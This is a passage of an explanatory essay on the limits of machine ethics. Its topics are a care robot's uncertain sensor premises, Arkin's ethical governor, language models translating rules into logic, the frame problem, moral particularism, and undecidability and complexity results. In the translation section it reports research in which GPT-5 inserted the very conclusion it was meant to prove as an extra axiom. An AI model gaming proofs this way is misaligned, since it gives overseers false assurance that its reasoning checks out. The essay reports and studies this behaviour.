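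A hospital can sometimes replace a moral predicate with a social one by settling the question in advance. If it publishes a list of medicines that patients must not miss, the robot can look up whether a missed dose counts as dangerous, because the people who wrote the list have already judged how much risk is too much. But if a patient's unusual illness makes an unlisted medicine vital, the robot will still follow the list and not count a missed dose as dangerous.

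### From a sensor reading to a premise

Suppose the robot must call the nurse whenever a patient is in danger, even if she has asked for secrecy. Five steps lead from the patient to the call:

1. **Detection.** A wristband measures her pulse, blood oxygen and movement.
2. **Classification.** A trained model compares these readings with those of earlier patients and gives a danger score of 0.83.
3. **Threshold.** Engineers have set the cutoff at 0.80, so the score counts as danger.
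4. **Symbol.** The program adds the statement InDanger(patient12) to its list of facts.
5. **Inference.** The prover combines this fact with the rule and derives that the robot ought to call the nurse.

The premise does not include the patient's score. Scores of 0.81 and 0.99 produce the same premise, and a score of 0.79 produces none.

Now suppose the detector has a sensitivity of 95%, so it raises an alarm for 95 of every 100 patients in danger. Its specificity is also 95%, so it stays quiet for 95 of every 100 who are safe. If danger is present in 1 check out of 100, then 10,000 checks turn out as follows:

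| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In danger | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure:

P(danger | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16.

The logic treats all 590 alarms as facts. If every patient had asked for secrecy, the robot would needlessly break 495 confidences, and in each case it would have a valid proof that it ought to do so.

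Checking twice would help. If the errors in the two checks were independent, a patient who set off both alarms would have about a 78% chance of being in danger. But a loose wristband will probably give the same false reading again. Engineers could also raise the threshold, but then the system would miss more emergencies as well as raise fewer false alarms.

Another option is to keep the probability and use it to weigh the two possible mistakes. At 16%, calling the nurse is worthwhile if missing a real danger is more than about five times as bad as breaking a confidence needlessly. Whoever sets the threshold makes this comparison, even if the threshold looks like a technical setting.

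Errors also accumulate when a rule has several conditions. If a proof uses five statements from detectors, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time.

### Arkin's ethical governor

The ethical governor is a component that checks each lethal action an armed robot proposes and blocks those that would break the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in 2009. Its inputs are the proposed action, information about the target and its surroundings, the limits of the mission area, and a set of stored rules. The design attaches a degree of certainty to labels such as "combatant", and the minimum certainty is set before each mission.

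The governor turns its inputs into statements such as TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark and TargetDiscriminated, which means that the system has properly identified the target. If both are true, one rule forbids the attack. The governor permits an attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one rule requires force. It then searches for the weapon and release position that would cause the least collateral damage. A lookup table limits that damage according to the target's military importance. For a target rated 2 out of 5, for example, the table permits low damage but not medium damage. The table thus defines the moral predicate "excessive", using hypothetical values that the researchers chose.

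They demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack. In another, an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a position for dropping a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

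The demonstration shows that the rules filter actions as intended when the statements about the target are correct, but not that a real drone could distinguish a fighter from a mourner. Arkin's team calls accurate identification in war a major assumption of the research.

The choice of predicates also matters. The team lists three prohibitions relevant to these scenarios, which cover targets outside the mission area, cultural property and hospitals. The funeral is safe because of the cemetery, but none of the three would protect the same mourners in an open field inside the attack zone. If the drone's map omitted the hospital, the governor would presumably have no statement that one was nearby, so the hospital prohibition would not apply either.

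### Language models as translators

Arkin's team could choose a few predicates in advance, but a general moral reasoner would have to describe whatever situation it meets. Singh, whose program applies Kant's universal law test, calls the missing component an input parser and considers it an open problem. In Singh's example, a drone has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. The parser would have to produce a maxim that includes the war, the hospital and the aim of ending the war soon, and although cameras might detect the buildings, they would not detect that aim.

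Language models are an obvious candidate for this job because they can turn almost any description into formulas. Researchers have tested how well they do this, mostly on laws, contracts and logic exercises.

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate part of an Australian telecommunications code on handling complaints. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on similar text wrote 45 rules, 36 of which fully matched a rule in a hand-written reference set of 52. In the final comparison, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, but they had more trouble choosing the basic predicates and the conditions of each rule. Confusing basic symbols was also every model's most frequent error in *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models in Natural-to-Formal Language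 Conversion* (2025).

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts the mistakes in failed translations into temporal logic. The most common were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and formulating a basic statement wrongly (29). In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even when the system violated the requirement. This kind of error is worse for a robot that has to obey the formula, because the robot could break a rule and still pass its own check.

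A parser catches a missing bracket, but neither a parser nor a theorem prover detects a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning (*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, 2026). In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) describe a model that translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. A second model checking the translation missed the change. They found little sign of systematic cheating when a model wrote the translation and proof together. But when they locked the translation before asking GPT-5 for a proof, it added an axiom in 107 of 909 attempts, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove.

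Using models to judge translations may not help much. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), 1,288 of 3,000 translations were malformed and only 692 matched the reference. Two of the judge models accepted nearly all the correct translations, but they also accepted about 90% or more of the incorrect ones.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each model translated a clause and a further statement into logic, and a solver checked whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The results were right in 74.5% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. All of Claude's code ran after up to three rounds of repair, so its remaining errors were not caused by code failing to run. One clause required only that a party return materials on request, but the translation added permissions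 and continuing duties.

### Where the moral judgment goes

Better models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but researchers dispute whether their words are grounded at all. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models avoid Harnad's problem without solving it, because people had already given the training text its meaning. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports that grounding can develop inside a model, including one that works with images. Either way, a model that reliably connects "on the floor" with pictures of people on floors would help the care robot. For moral predicates, whose judgment the translation contains matters more than whether the model's words are grounded.

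In an example from *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, a model supplies that judgment. A patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises include respect for autonomy and the value of promoting well-being, and the conclusion to prove is that one ought to treat the patient. The first proof failed because a step was missing. GPT-4o then proposed the premise that when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence". Many doctors would agree, but this premise contains most of the moral conclusion, and the model added it to complete the proof.

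The way a dilemma is translated can also rule out options in advance. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to write the facts of a dilemma as true-or-false variables and, when possible, to make its two duties mutually exclusive. A model that followed this prompt could reduce the care robot's choice to telling the nurse or not telling her, leaving out the option of reminding the patient.

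People who translate by hand make such judgments too. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. They agreed on the meaning of about half the terms and only 3% of the rules. After they settled on a shared vocabulary, they agreed on between 26% and 53% of the rules. So there may be no single correct translation to compare with a model's.

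A formal translation at least makes the added judgments visible. Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a verdict, and showing these to a lawyer. A hospital could likewise accept or reject the general premise that a confused patient's refusal does not count before the robot relies on it. Such a review helps less with judging whether a particular patient is confused, which the robot has to do on the spot.

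## Deciding which facts matter

A robot with perfect sensors would still have far more facts than it could use. It would have to work out which facts its next action would change, and which bear on whether that action is right. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrow version of the first difficulty, which they called the frame problem. Philosophers later used the name for the wider problem of deciding which facts are relevant.

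### What an action leaves unchanged

Suppose the patient has missed her dose and the nurse doesn't know. The care robot's program has two rules about the effects of actions: after the robot moves to a room, it is in that room, and after it tells the nurse about the dose, she knows. The robot now drives to the linen room. In classical logic, these rules don't settle whether the nurse now knows, because they don't exclude the possibility that driving there informed her, so the robot cannot prove that it has kept the secret.

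Programmers can add a frame axiom, which states that a certain action doesn't change a certain fact. Here, the axiom would be that if the nurse doesn't know before the robot moves, she doesn't know afterwards. But most actions don't change most facts, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* estimates that a program needs almost as many frame axioms as the number of actions times the number of facts. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that is about 100,000 axioms, or up to 200,000 if the program needs separate axioms for facts that stay true and facts that stay false.

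Raymond Reiter's solution needs only one axiom for each fact. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, in *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, call it a successor-state axiom. For a fact F and any possible action a in situation s, it has the form

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)),

where do(a, s) is the situation after the action, γ⁺ covers every way an action can make F true, and γ⁻ covers every way it can make F false. So F is true afterwards if the action made it true, or if it was true already and the action didn't make it false. If telling the nurse is the only way she can find out, and nothing makes her forget, the axiom is

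NurseKnows(do(a, s)) ↔ a = tell_nurse ∨ NurseKnows(s).

The robot can now prove that the nurse still doesn't know after it drives to the linen room, because driving there is not the same action as telling her. The same line covers mopping, recharging and every other action except telling her.

In *Lecture 1*, Soutchanski (2025) counts one such axiom per fact, plus one axiom per action to state when the action is possible. The example then needs 1,100 axioms instead of 200,000, not counting the routine ones that make differently named actions distinct.

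The saving depends on the assumption that the designers have listed everything that can change each fact. Suppose the robot carries the untouched pill back to the nurses' station, where the nurse sees it. The axiom still implies that she doesn't know, because returning a tray doesn't count as telling her. Soutchanski therefore says that Reiter's approach solves the problem only "sometimes", when actions are simple, have definite results and happen one at a time, and the designers have already spelled out their indirect effects.

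Inferring what stays the same after an action is a further difficulty. According to *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999), successor-state axioms solve only the problem of stating it. A program might still work through 1,000 axioms after every move to carry its unchanged facts forward. Most programs avoid this by updating only the few entries an action affects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

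### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the wider problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 had stored the fact that the bomb was on the wagon but had not inferred that the bomb would come out too.

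Its designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes while it is working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones. Its bomb also explodes while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

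A good set of successor-state axioms would let R1 prove both that the bomb moves with the wagon and that the walls keep their colour. Nothing in the axioms marks the first proof as more urgent.

People rarely get stuck like this. Dennett points out that someone making a turkey sandwich at midnight relies on countless facts without considering each one, such as the fact that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. Yet they would change plans at once if they heard the turkey was poisoned.

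Relevance also depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognize the context from features that it must first pick out as relevant. Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

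Fast retrieval doesn't remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone thinks to type those two words. Another answer is that people overlook things too, so a robot may stop searching at some point. Jerry Fodor replied that the designer still has to decide which facts the robot should consider before it stops.

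### Facts that change a moral verdict

In ethics, the robot has to find the relevant facts and also determine what they count for. Starting from the patient's refusal and her request for secrecy, each row below adds one fact to those above it:

| Added fact | What the robot should apparently do |
|---|---|
| None | Stay silent for now |
| The medicine prevents seizures | Tell the nurse |
| A doctor cancelled the prescription this afternoon | Stay silent |
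| The doctor meant to cancel another patient's prescription | Tell the nurse |
| The nurse has spotted the mistake and is bringing the dose herself | Stay silent |

Such cases are the main motivation for moral particularism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Particularists hold that whether an act is right depends on how the relevant features combine in the particular case, not on principles. Principles often have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. The hospital could write all four facts into its confidentiality rule, but a fifth would soon come up. Nobody has written a complete rule, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

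Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, use the frame problem to argue that general principles cannot capture all of morality. Cognitive scientists often explain thinking as the manipulation of mental representations by rules a programmer could write down. Horgan and Timmons argue that this approach has persistently failed to explain how people find what is relevant, so people probably don't rely on such rules. They conclude that people can master morality without a system of exceptionless principles, and they take this to support the view that morality has no such system.

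The conclusion about how people think is better supported than the one about morality. Act utilitarianism is a principle without exceptions, and its supporters can accept everything Horgan and Timmons say about human thinking if they use the principle only as a criterion of right action, as Cloos suggests. This doesn't much help someone building a top-down machine, who needs a principle that a program can apply.

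Jonathan Dancy, probably the best-known particularist, makes a separate claim called holism about reasons. A feature that counts for an act in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. Dancy compares this to evidence. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

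The patient's request for secrecy, which normally counts in favour of silence, could reverse in the same way. Suppose she has been hiding pills to take an overdose, and has asked for secrecy each time. Her request is now a reason to tell the nurse. W. D. Ross would more likely say that the request still counts for silence but the danger outweighs it. Both descriptions lead to the same act, but they require different programs. On Ross's view, a duty always counts in the same direction, so designers only have to find its strength, whereas on Dancy's view they cannot even give the request a fixed plus or minus sign.

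Stenseke's salad example shows what goes wrong with adding up separate scores for each ingredient. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple each score above 9 on a scale from −10 to 10, so the sum would favor combining them, but the two together score −10. Scoring every combination would avoid the mistake, but the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added ingredient.

Holism alone does not rule out principles. Under one possible rule, a request for secrecy favours silence unless the patient is hoarding pills, in which case it favours telling. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend finite, exceptionless principles and are prepared to accept holism, while Roger Crisp and Joseph Raz deny that there are such principles but reject holism. A programmer faces a serious problem only if features can change which action they favour and no finite list of conditions can specify when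 they do.

Particularism also doesn't imply that everything matters equally. Hicks argues in *Particularism Doesn’t Flatten* that particularists need not treat every feature as a possible moral reason, and that even if they did, not every feature would be directly morally relevant. The colour of a hospital wall is never in itself a reason to break a confidence. But suppose the medicine is digoxin, a heart drug, and the patient mentions that the white walls have begun to look yellow. Yellowed vision can be a sign of too much digoxin, so a doctor should hear about it soon, and the patient may be right to refuse the dose. The colour matters only because of its connection with harm, but a robot that had classed all facts about walls as irrelevant, as R2D1 might, would miss the warning.

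### Ways to limit the search

One reply is to keep the machine in a closed domain, where people have settled the relevant facts in advance. AI's early successes, such as chess programs, came in domains like this. MedEthEx, which has three duties and 18 possible cases, is an example from ethics. A hospital ward is harder to close off, because patients can say anything. If the program has no symbol for what the patient sees, it treats her remark about the walls as part of an ordinary refusal. It also can't refer the case to a person as unusual, because nothing it represents is unusual. The hospital could have the program pass on every remark it fails to classify, but this would cause some interruptions and break some confidences.

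Default rules make exceptions easier to manage. In 1980, before the successor-state axioms, Reiter proposed a "frame default", under which a fact stays as it was unless there is evidence that it changed. Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that the idea was untested and suspect for years, until advances in logic programming and solvers vindicated it and made it the basis of important applications. The care robot's rule about staying silent unless something excuses it has the same form. After a near miss with digoxin, programmers could add an exception for yellowed vision and leave the other rules alone, but before the near miss the program would have stayed silent.

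The frame default works because most actions change few facts, but Fodor noted that this depends on which facts one counts. He defined every particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A programmer can leave fridgeons out of the vocabulary, but some facts of the same form matter morally. When the robot breaks one patient's confidence, the other 39 patients on the ward become people who have confided in a robot that breaks confidences.

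A designer could also give the robot a fixed list of features that matter directly, such as harm, benefit and autonomy. This fits Hicks's distinction, and many moral theories supply such a list. The robot then has a few definite questions to answer about each case, but any number of facts may help to answer them, including the colour of the walls. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning in AI, finds no general method for identifying morally relevant features before applying a norm, and no unified computational account of how people do it.

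The best reply to the digoxin case is to write the rule's purpose into the rule. The hospital might tell the robot to keep confidences so that patients can speak freely without endangering themselves. The robot then needs no separate exception for yellowed vision, because silence would defeat part of the purpose. The purpose also narrows the search to facts about openness and safety. But the robot needs enough medical knowledge to recognize those facts, and the hospital can no longer tell from the wording alone what the robot will do.

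### What language models change

Language models provide much of the knowledge these replies assume. A model trained on medical text can connect yellow walls with digoxin even though nobody wrote a rule about either. It can also explain what goes wrong with R1's plan, though Dennett's story is famous enough that its training data may include the answer.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) presents the frame problem as a written prompt. This tests part of the problem, whether a model can select the relevant facts from a description. But the prompt's writer has already narrowed the facts to a few sentences, while a hospital robot has to start from everything in its sensor data and records.

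Tests of moral relevance have become more demanding. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) give a model a short story and ask for up to five morally relevant features. The model has to divide 100 points among them by importance, give reasons, recommend an action, and state what else it would need to know. The last question suits the care robot, since the right response to "the walls look yellow" may be to ask which medicine she takes. The scoring compares the model's answers with those of ethicists, so it works only for cases that ethicists have already answered. *Position* makes the related complaint that benchmarks in general cover only the features their designers anticipated.

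Using a second model as the judge would be circular, because the judge would need the ability being tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) therefore checks for stability. If two versions of a story differ only in ways that should not matter morally, the model should pick out much the same features in both. For the care robot, testers might change the patient's name or the day of the week. This would expose a model that responds to irrelevant details, but a model that ignored consent in every version would still pass. The testers must also decide which changes don't matter. Repainting the walls usually shouldn't change the answer, but it could if the patient takes digoxin, because too much of the drug can make things look yellow.

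Good answers may also come from imitation. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a model reproduces the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models' failures count against crediting them with robust moral competence, even though their answers can be appropriate and persuasive. Imitation should concern a hospital even if it doesn't care whether the robot understands anything, because an imitated pattern is most likely to fail in a case unlike those the model learned from.

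When a robot must prove its verdicts, the proofs depend on which facts are selected. Suppose a language model reads the records and the conversation, selects ten relevant facts and passes them to a theorem prover, which derives that the robot may stay silent. If the rules have exceptions and the logic is nonmonotonic, an eleventh fact might reverse the verdict. The proof therefore supports silence only if the model omitted nothing important, much as Reiter's axioms are correct only if designers have listed every cause of change.

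The prover can check part of this assumption by testing every recorded fact against every written exception, but it can't check for facts or exceptions that nobody wrote down. A language model can suggest more of both, and the hospital can add the good suggestions before the robot starts work. The list may still be incomplete when the model has no more to suggest. The hospital could avoid the assumption by writing a rule with no exceptions, such as never telling anyone what a patient asks to keep secret. An omitted fact couldn't overturn the proof under that rule, and the robot would say nothing about the yellow walls.

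## What cannot be computed, and what takes too long

Even a care robot with every relevant fact and a complete set of rules has to work out what they imply. Some questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers them correctly for every input, however long it runs. Others have an algorithm that always finds the answer but might take centuries. A faster computer may help with these slow problems, but not with undecidable ones.

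### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a week might stop the next day or run forever.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, give a short proof by contradiction:

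1. Suppose a program H always determines correctly whether a given program stops on a given input.
2. Write a second program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text.
3. If H's answer is yes, D enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H's answer was no, which is wrong. If D runs forever, H's answer was yes, which is also wrong.

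So H cannot exist.

Turing and Alonzo Church used results of this kind to show that first-order validity is undecidable. A sentence is valid if it is true in every possible situation. For any program, a logician can write a first-order sentence that is valid exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that decided validity would also solve the halting problem. A systematic theorem prover will find a proof if one exists, but because validity is undecidable, it may search forever if none does.

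A model finder can't always end the search, because it usually looks only for finite situations. Suppose that under a hospital's rules, everyone has a superior, a superior's superior is also one's own superior, and nobody is their own superior. These rules are consistent, but only a hospital with infinitely many people could satisfy them. A prover would never derive a contradiction from them, and a search through finite hospitals would never find a match.

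### The engineer's switch software

Englert and colleagues use four trolley cases to separate the reasons an agent may fail to do the right thing. In one, both options injure people, so neither is clearly right. In another, a villain is about to switch the trolley towards some workers, and the agent can stop her only by shooting her. The agent doesn't know that she is about to change her mind. In a third, she pulls the lever, but rust has jammed the switch, so shooting her would again be needless. A person could go wrong in these three cases as easily as a machine.

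None of these excuses applies in the fourth case. The same woman, who now seems to have reformed, has written software to control the switch and hands over the complete source code. A robot guard must detain her if the software would ever send a trolley onto a track where people are working. Otherwise it must release her and let her install the software. The code determines which choice is right, and the robot can read all of it, but no program can choose correctly for every piece of software she might deliver.

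It might seem to help if she promised that her software always stops quickly. Englert and colleagues prove that it does not. By their theorem, no algorithm can decide whether a program ever executes a given instruction, even if the program always stops in linear time, meaning that its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of its input. To see why, take any program P and write switch software that does the following:

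1. Read an input signal and count its length, n.
2. Simulate the first n steps of P.
3. If P stops within those steps, send the trolley onto the closed track.
4. Otherwise, stop without touching the switch.

Suppose a piece of software receives a signal, runs a program P for one step per symbol in the signal, and executes a dangerous instruction if P has stopped by then. Every run ends quickly, but some signal triggers the dangerous instruction if and only if P eventually stops. A guard that could always recognize dangerous software would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Testing can't replace a proof that the software is safe, because if P stops after a billion steps, every signal shorter than a billion symbols is harmless.

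The theorem assumes that the input can be any length. If the switch accepts only 64-bit signals, the problem becomes decidable, because the guard can in principle test every signal. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them, so testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

Rice's theorem (1953) is broader. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a proof that works much like the switch example. Suppose a robot first runs a program P and then, if P stops, reveals a patient's secret. The robot keeps the secret exactly when P never stops, so no algorithm can identify all the robots that keep secrets. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial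 Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a given non-trivial standard.

Whether Rice's theorem applies to being moral depends on what "moral" means. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) asks whether being moral is a trivial property, one that every program has or none does. If no machine can be moral, it is trivial, and a checker that rejects every machine is always correct. The theorem covers only what a program computes, so it does not directly apply to a standard for how the program reasons, such as acting on the right maxim. Stenseke suggests, by analogy with the theorem, that no moral language can be decidable while people disagree about what moral words mean. But disagreement is a separate problem, because a program could apply either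 side's definition if that definition were simple enough, and agreeing on a definition would not make it decidable.

### Confirming that a maxim is permissible

The universal law test creates a similar difficulty if it permits every maxim that yields no contradiction. In first-order logic, a machine can confirm that a maxim is forbidden by finding a contradiction, but to confirm that a maxim is permissible, it has to establish that no contradiction exists.

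Suppose a robot's maxim is to keep a secret while program P is running and reveal it when P stops, for the purpose of ensuring that nobody ever learns the secret. The background facts describe how programs run. If P stops, the machine can prove this by following P step by step, and the maxim defeats its own purpose. If P never stops, the maxim passes, but no algorithm can confirm this for every such P.

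The result doesn't depend on this odd maxim. If maxims and background facts can include any first-order sentence, no program can confirm every case that is free of contradiction. If one could, designers could run it alongside a prover that finds every contradiction. One of the two would always finish, so together they would decide first-order validity, which is impossible.

Designers therefore have to choose what the machine does when the search runs out of time. If it permits the maxim, it will permit some maxims whose contradictions take longer to find. If it forbids the maxim, as Olson's logic does when a maxim has not been proved permissible, it will also forbid some harmless ones.

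### The cost of choosing the best plan

Stenseke measures how much computation utilitarian choice requires by counting the options an agent has to evaluate. To isolate this factor, he first assumes that the agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the total value of any option in a single step. Choosing the best of n acts then takes n evaluations.

But the care robot can do several things in one evening, such as remind the patient, call a doctor, tell the nurse and bring a glass of water. As in Stenseke's salad, two good choices can combine badly. For example, a reminder and a visit from the nurse within five minutes could feel like harassment. Each combination is therefore a separate option, and n acts give 2ⁿ − 1 options. Order can matter too, since reminding the patient before telling the nurse gives the patient a chance to take the dose and keep her secret.

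| Available acts | One act | Up to two acts, ignoring order | Any number, ignoring order | Any number, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a billion evaluations per second, the last entry would take about 210 years. The count assumes that the robot never repeats an act and that nothing on the ward changes while it calculates.

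The numbers grow this fast because the acts interact. If their values added up, the robot could evaluate each act once and perform every act with a positive value. Designers can also reduce the work by limiting the length of a plan. With at most two acts, the work grows only with the square of n, but the best plan may need three.

Following rules can take much less computation than weighing consequences. Stenseke cites a 2020 study by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to judge whether a plan is permissible. Under a rule that judges the acts themselves, the time needed grows in proportion to the size of the problem. Judging a plan by utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving it may take an enormous amount of time.

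Stenseke still rejects the general claim that duty-based ethics is easier to compute. One version of the golden rule requires an agent to check each act against the preferences of everyone affected. With two acts, five preferences per person and eight billion people, that makes 80 billion checks. A fast computer could do them in minutes, but only if someone had already collected the preferences.

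### Forecasts and hidden facts

Without an oracle, the robot has to predict the consequences of each act. Stenseke describes a Bayesian network for a trolley accident with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether it is a public holiday and whether the operators are stressed. Eight variables have 256 possible combinations, and 40 have about a trillion. If each variable depends only on the one before it, a program can calculate the probabilities one variable at a time, without listing every combination. But for networks in general, calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

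Approximating the probabilities is also NP-hard in general. Fast approximations exist for networks that exclude extreme probabilities, such as those close to zero. But a moral decision may depend on an extreme probability, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a medicine kills the patient.

Planning becomes harder when the robot can observe only part of the ward, because it has to consider what each action would reveal as well as what it would change. Finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, and with no limit on the number of steps it is undecidable. Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any child may get into mischief while nobody is watching. A robot with 40 patients has the same problem, since their conditions change while it is in another room. In the general form of this problem, even finding a plan guaranteed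 to be close to the best is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

A robot needs more computation if it also has to account for other people's expectations. The nurse may act on what she thinks the robot will do, which depends on what she thinks it believes about her. If a robot considers four models of other agents at each of four levels of such reasoning, it has to solve 256 partially observable planning problems.

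### What the refutation of 2026 changed

Most of these claims about running time compare a moral problem with a standard one. A common choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition, called a clause, has at most three variables. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP contains those for which a computer can check a proposed solution efficiently. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

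Even if P and NP differ, NP-hardness does not determine how slow the best algorithm must be, as Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh explain in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Researchers often addressed this by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013), who proposed it, called it a hypothesis rather than a conjecture because they were agnostic about whether it was true.

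The exponential time hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations found by their AI models. According to Aaronson (2026), the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slightly slower than exponential growth but still much faster than polynomial growth. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, notes that whether P equals NP remains open.

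Because ETH has been refuted, it can no longer support the claim that a moral problem takes exponential time, though the claim may still be true for another reason. Stenseke's survey assumes only that P and NP differ, so its NP-hardness results still stand. The count of 2ⁿ − 1 options doesn't need even that assumption. If the value of one combination can't be inferred from the others, the robot cannot rule out that the one it skipped was the best. The undecidability results are also unaffected, because they concern whether any algorithm exists, however slow.

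The new algorithm would not help a robot in practice either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer could store an input long enough to benefit. A method from 1985 does better on inputs of ordinary size. With 100 variables, exhaustive search may have to try about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. The 1985 method's step count grows with powers of the golden ratio (about 1.618), so it needs roughly 8 × 10²⁰ steps multiplied by the length of the formula. Szeider's calculation applies only to OpenAI's algorithm, and a later algorithm may be more practical.

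### Whether moral machines are impossible

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible", where a perfect machine would find the best answer to every problem its theory poses. This follows from the results, given the usual assumptions about P and NP, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can act well. Stenseke recommends that designers aim for the best achievable with limited time and memory. Designers then have to decide how far short of the best answer is acceptable. For example, a fast approximation that saves 50 people may be hard to defend if the best plan would save 100.

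Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, draws the stronger conclusion that machines which infer their principles from data cannot be moral agents. In the paper's example, a military drone is on its way to bomb enemy aircraft when civilians gather near the target. The drone has to reconsider the attack against its commitments to destroy military targets, limit collateral damage and obey international law. Because of the halting problem, no separate checking machine can always predict whether the drone will reach a new decision. The drone might therefore carry out the strike only because it was still calculating. Passamonti leaves open how far the argument applies to top-down machines.

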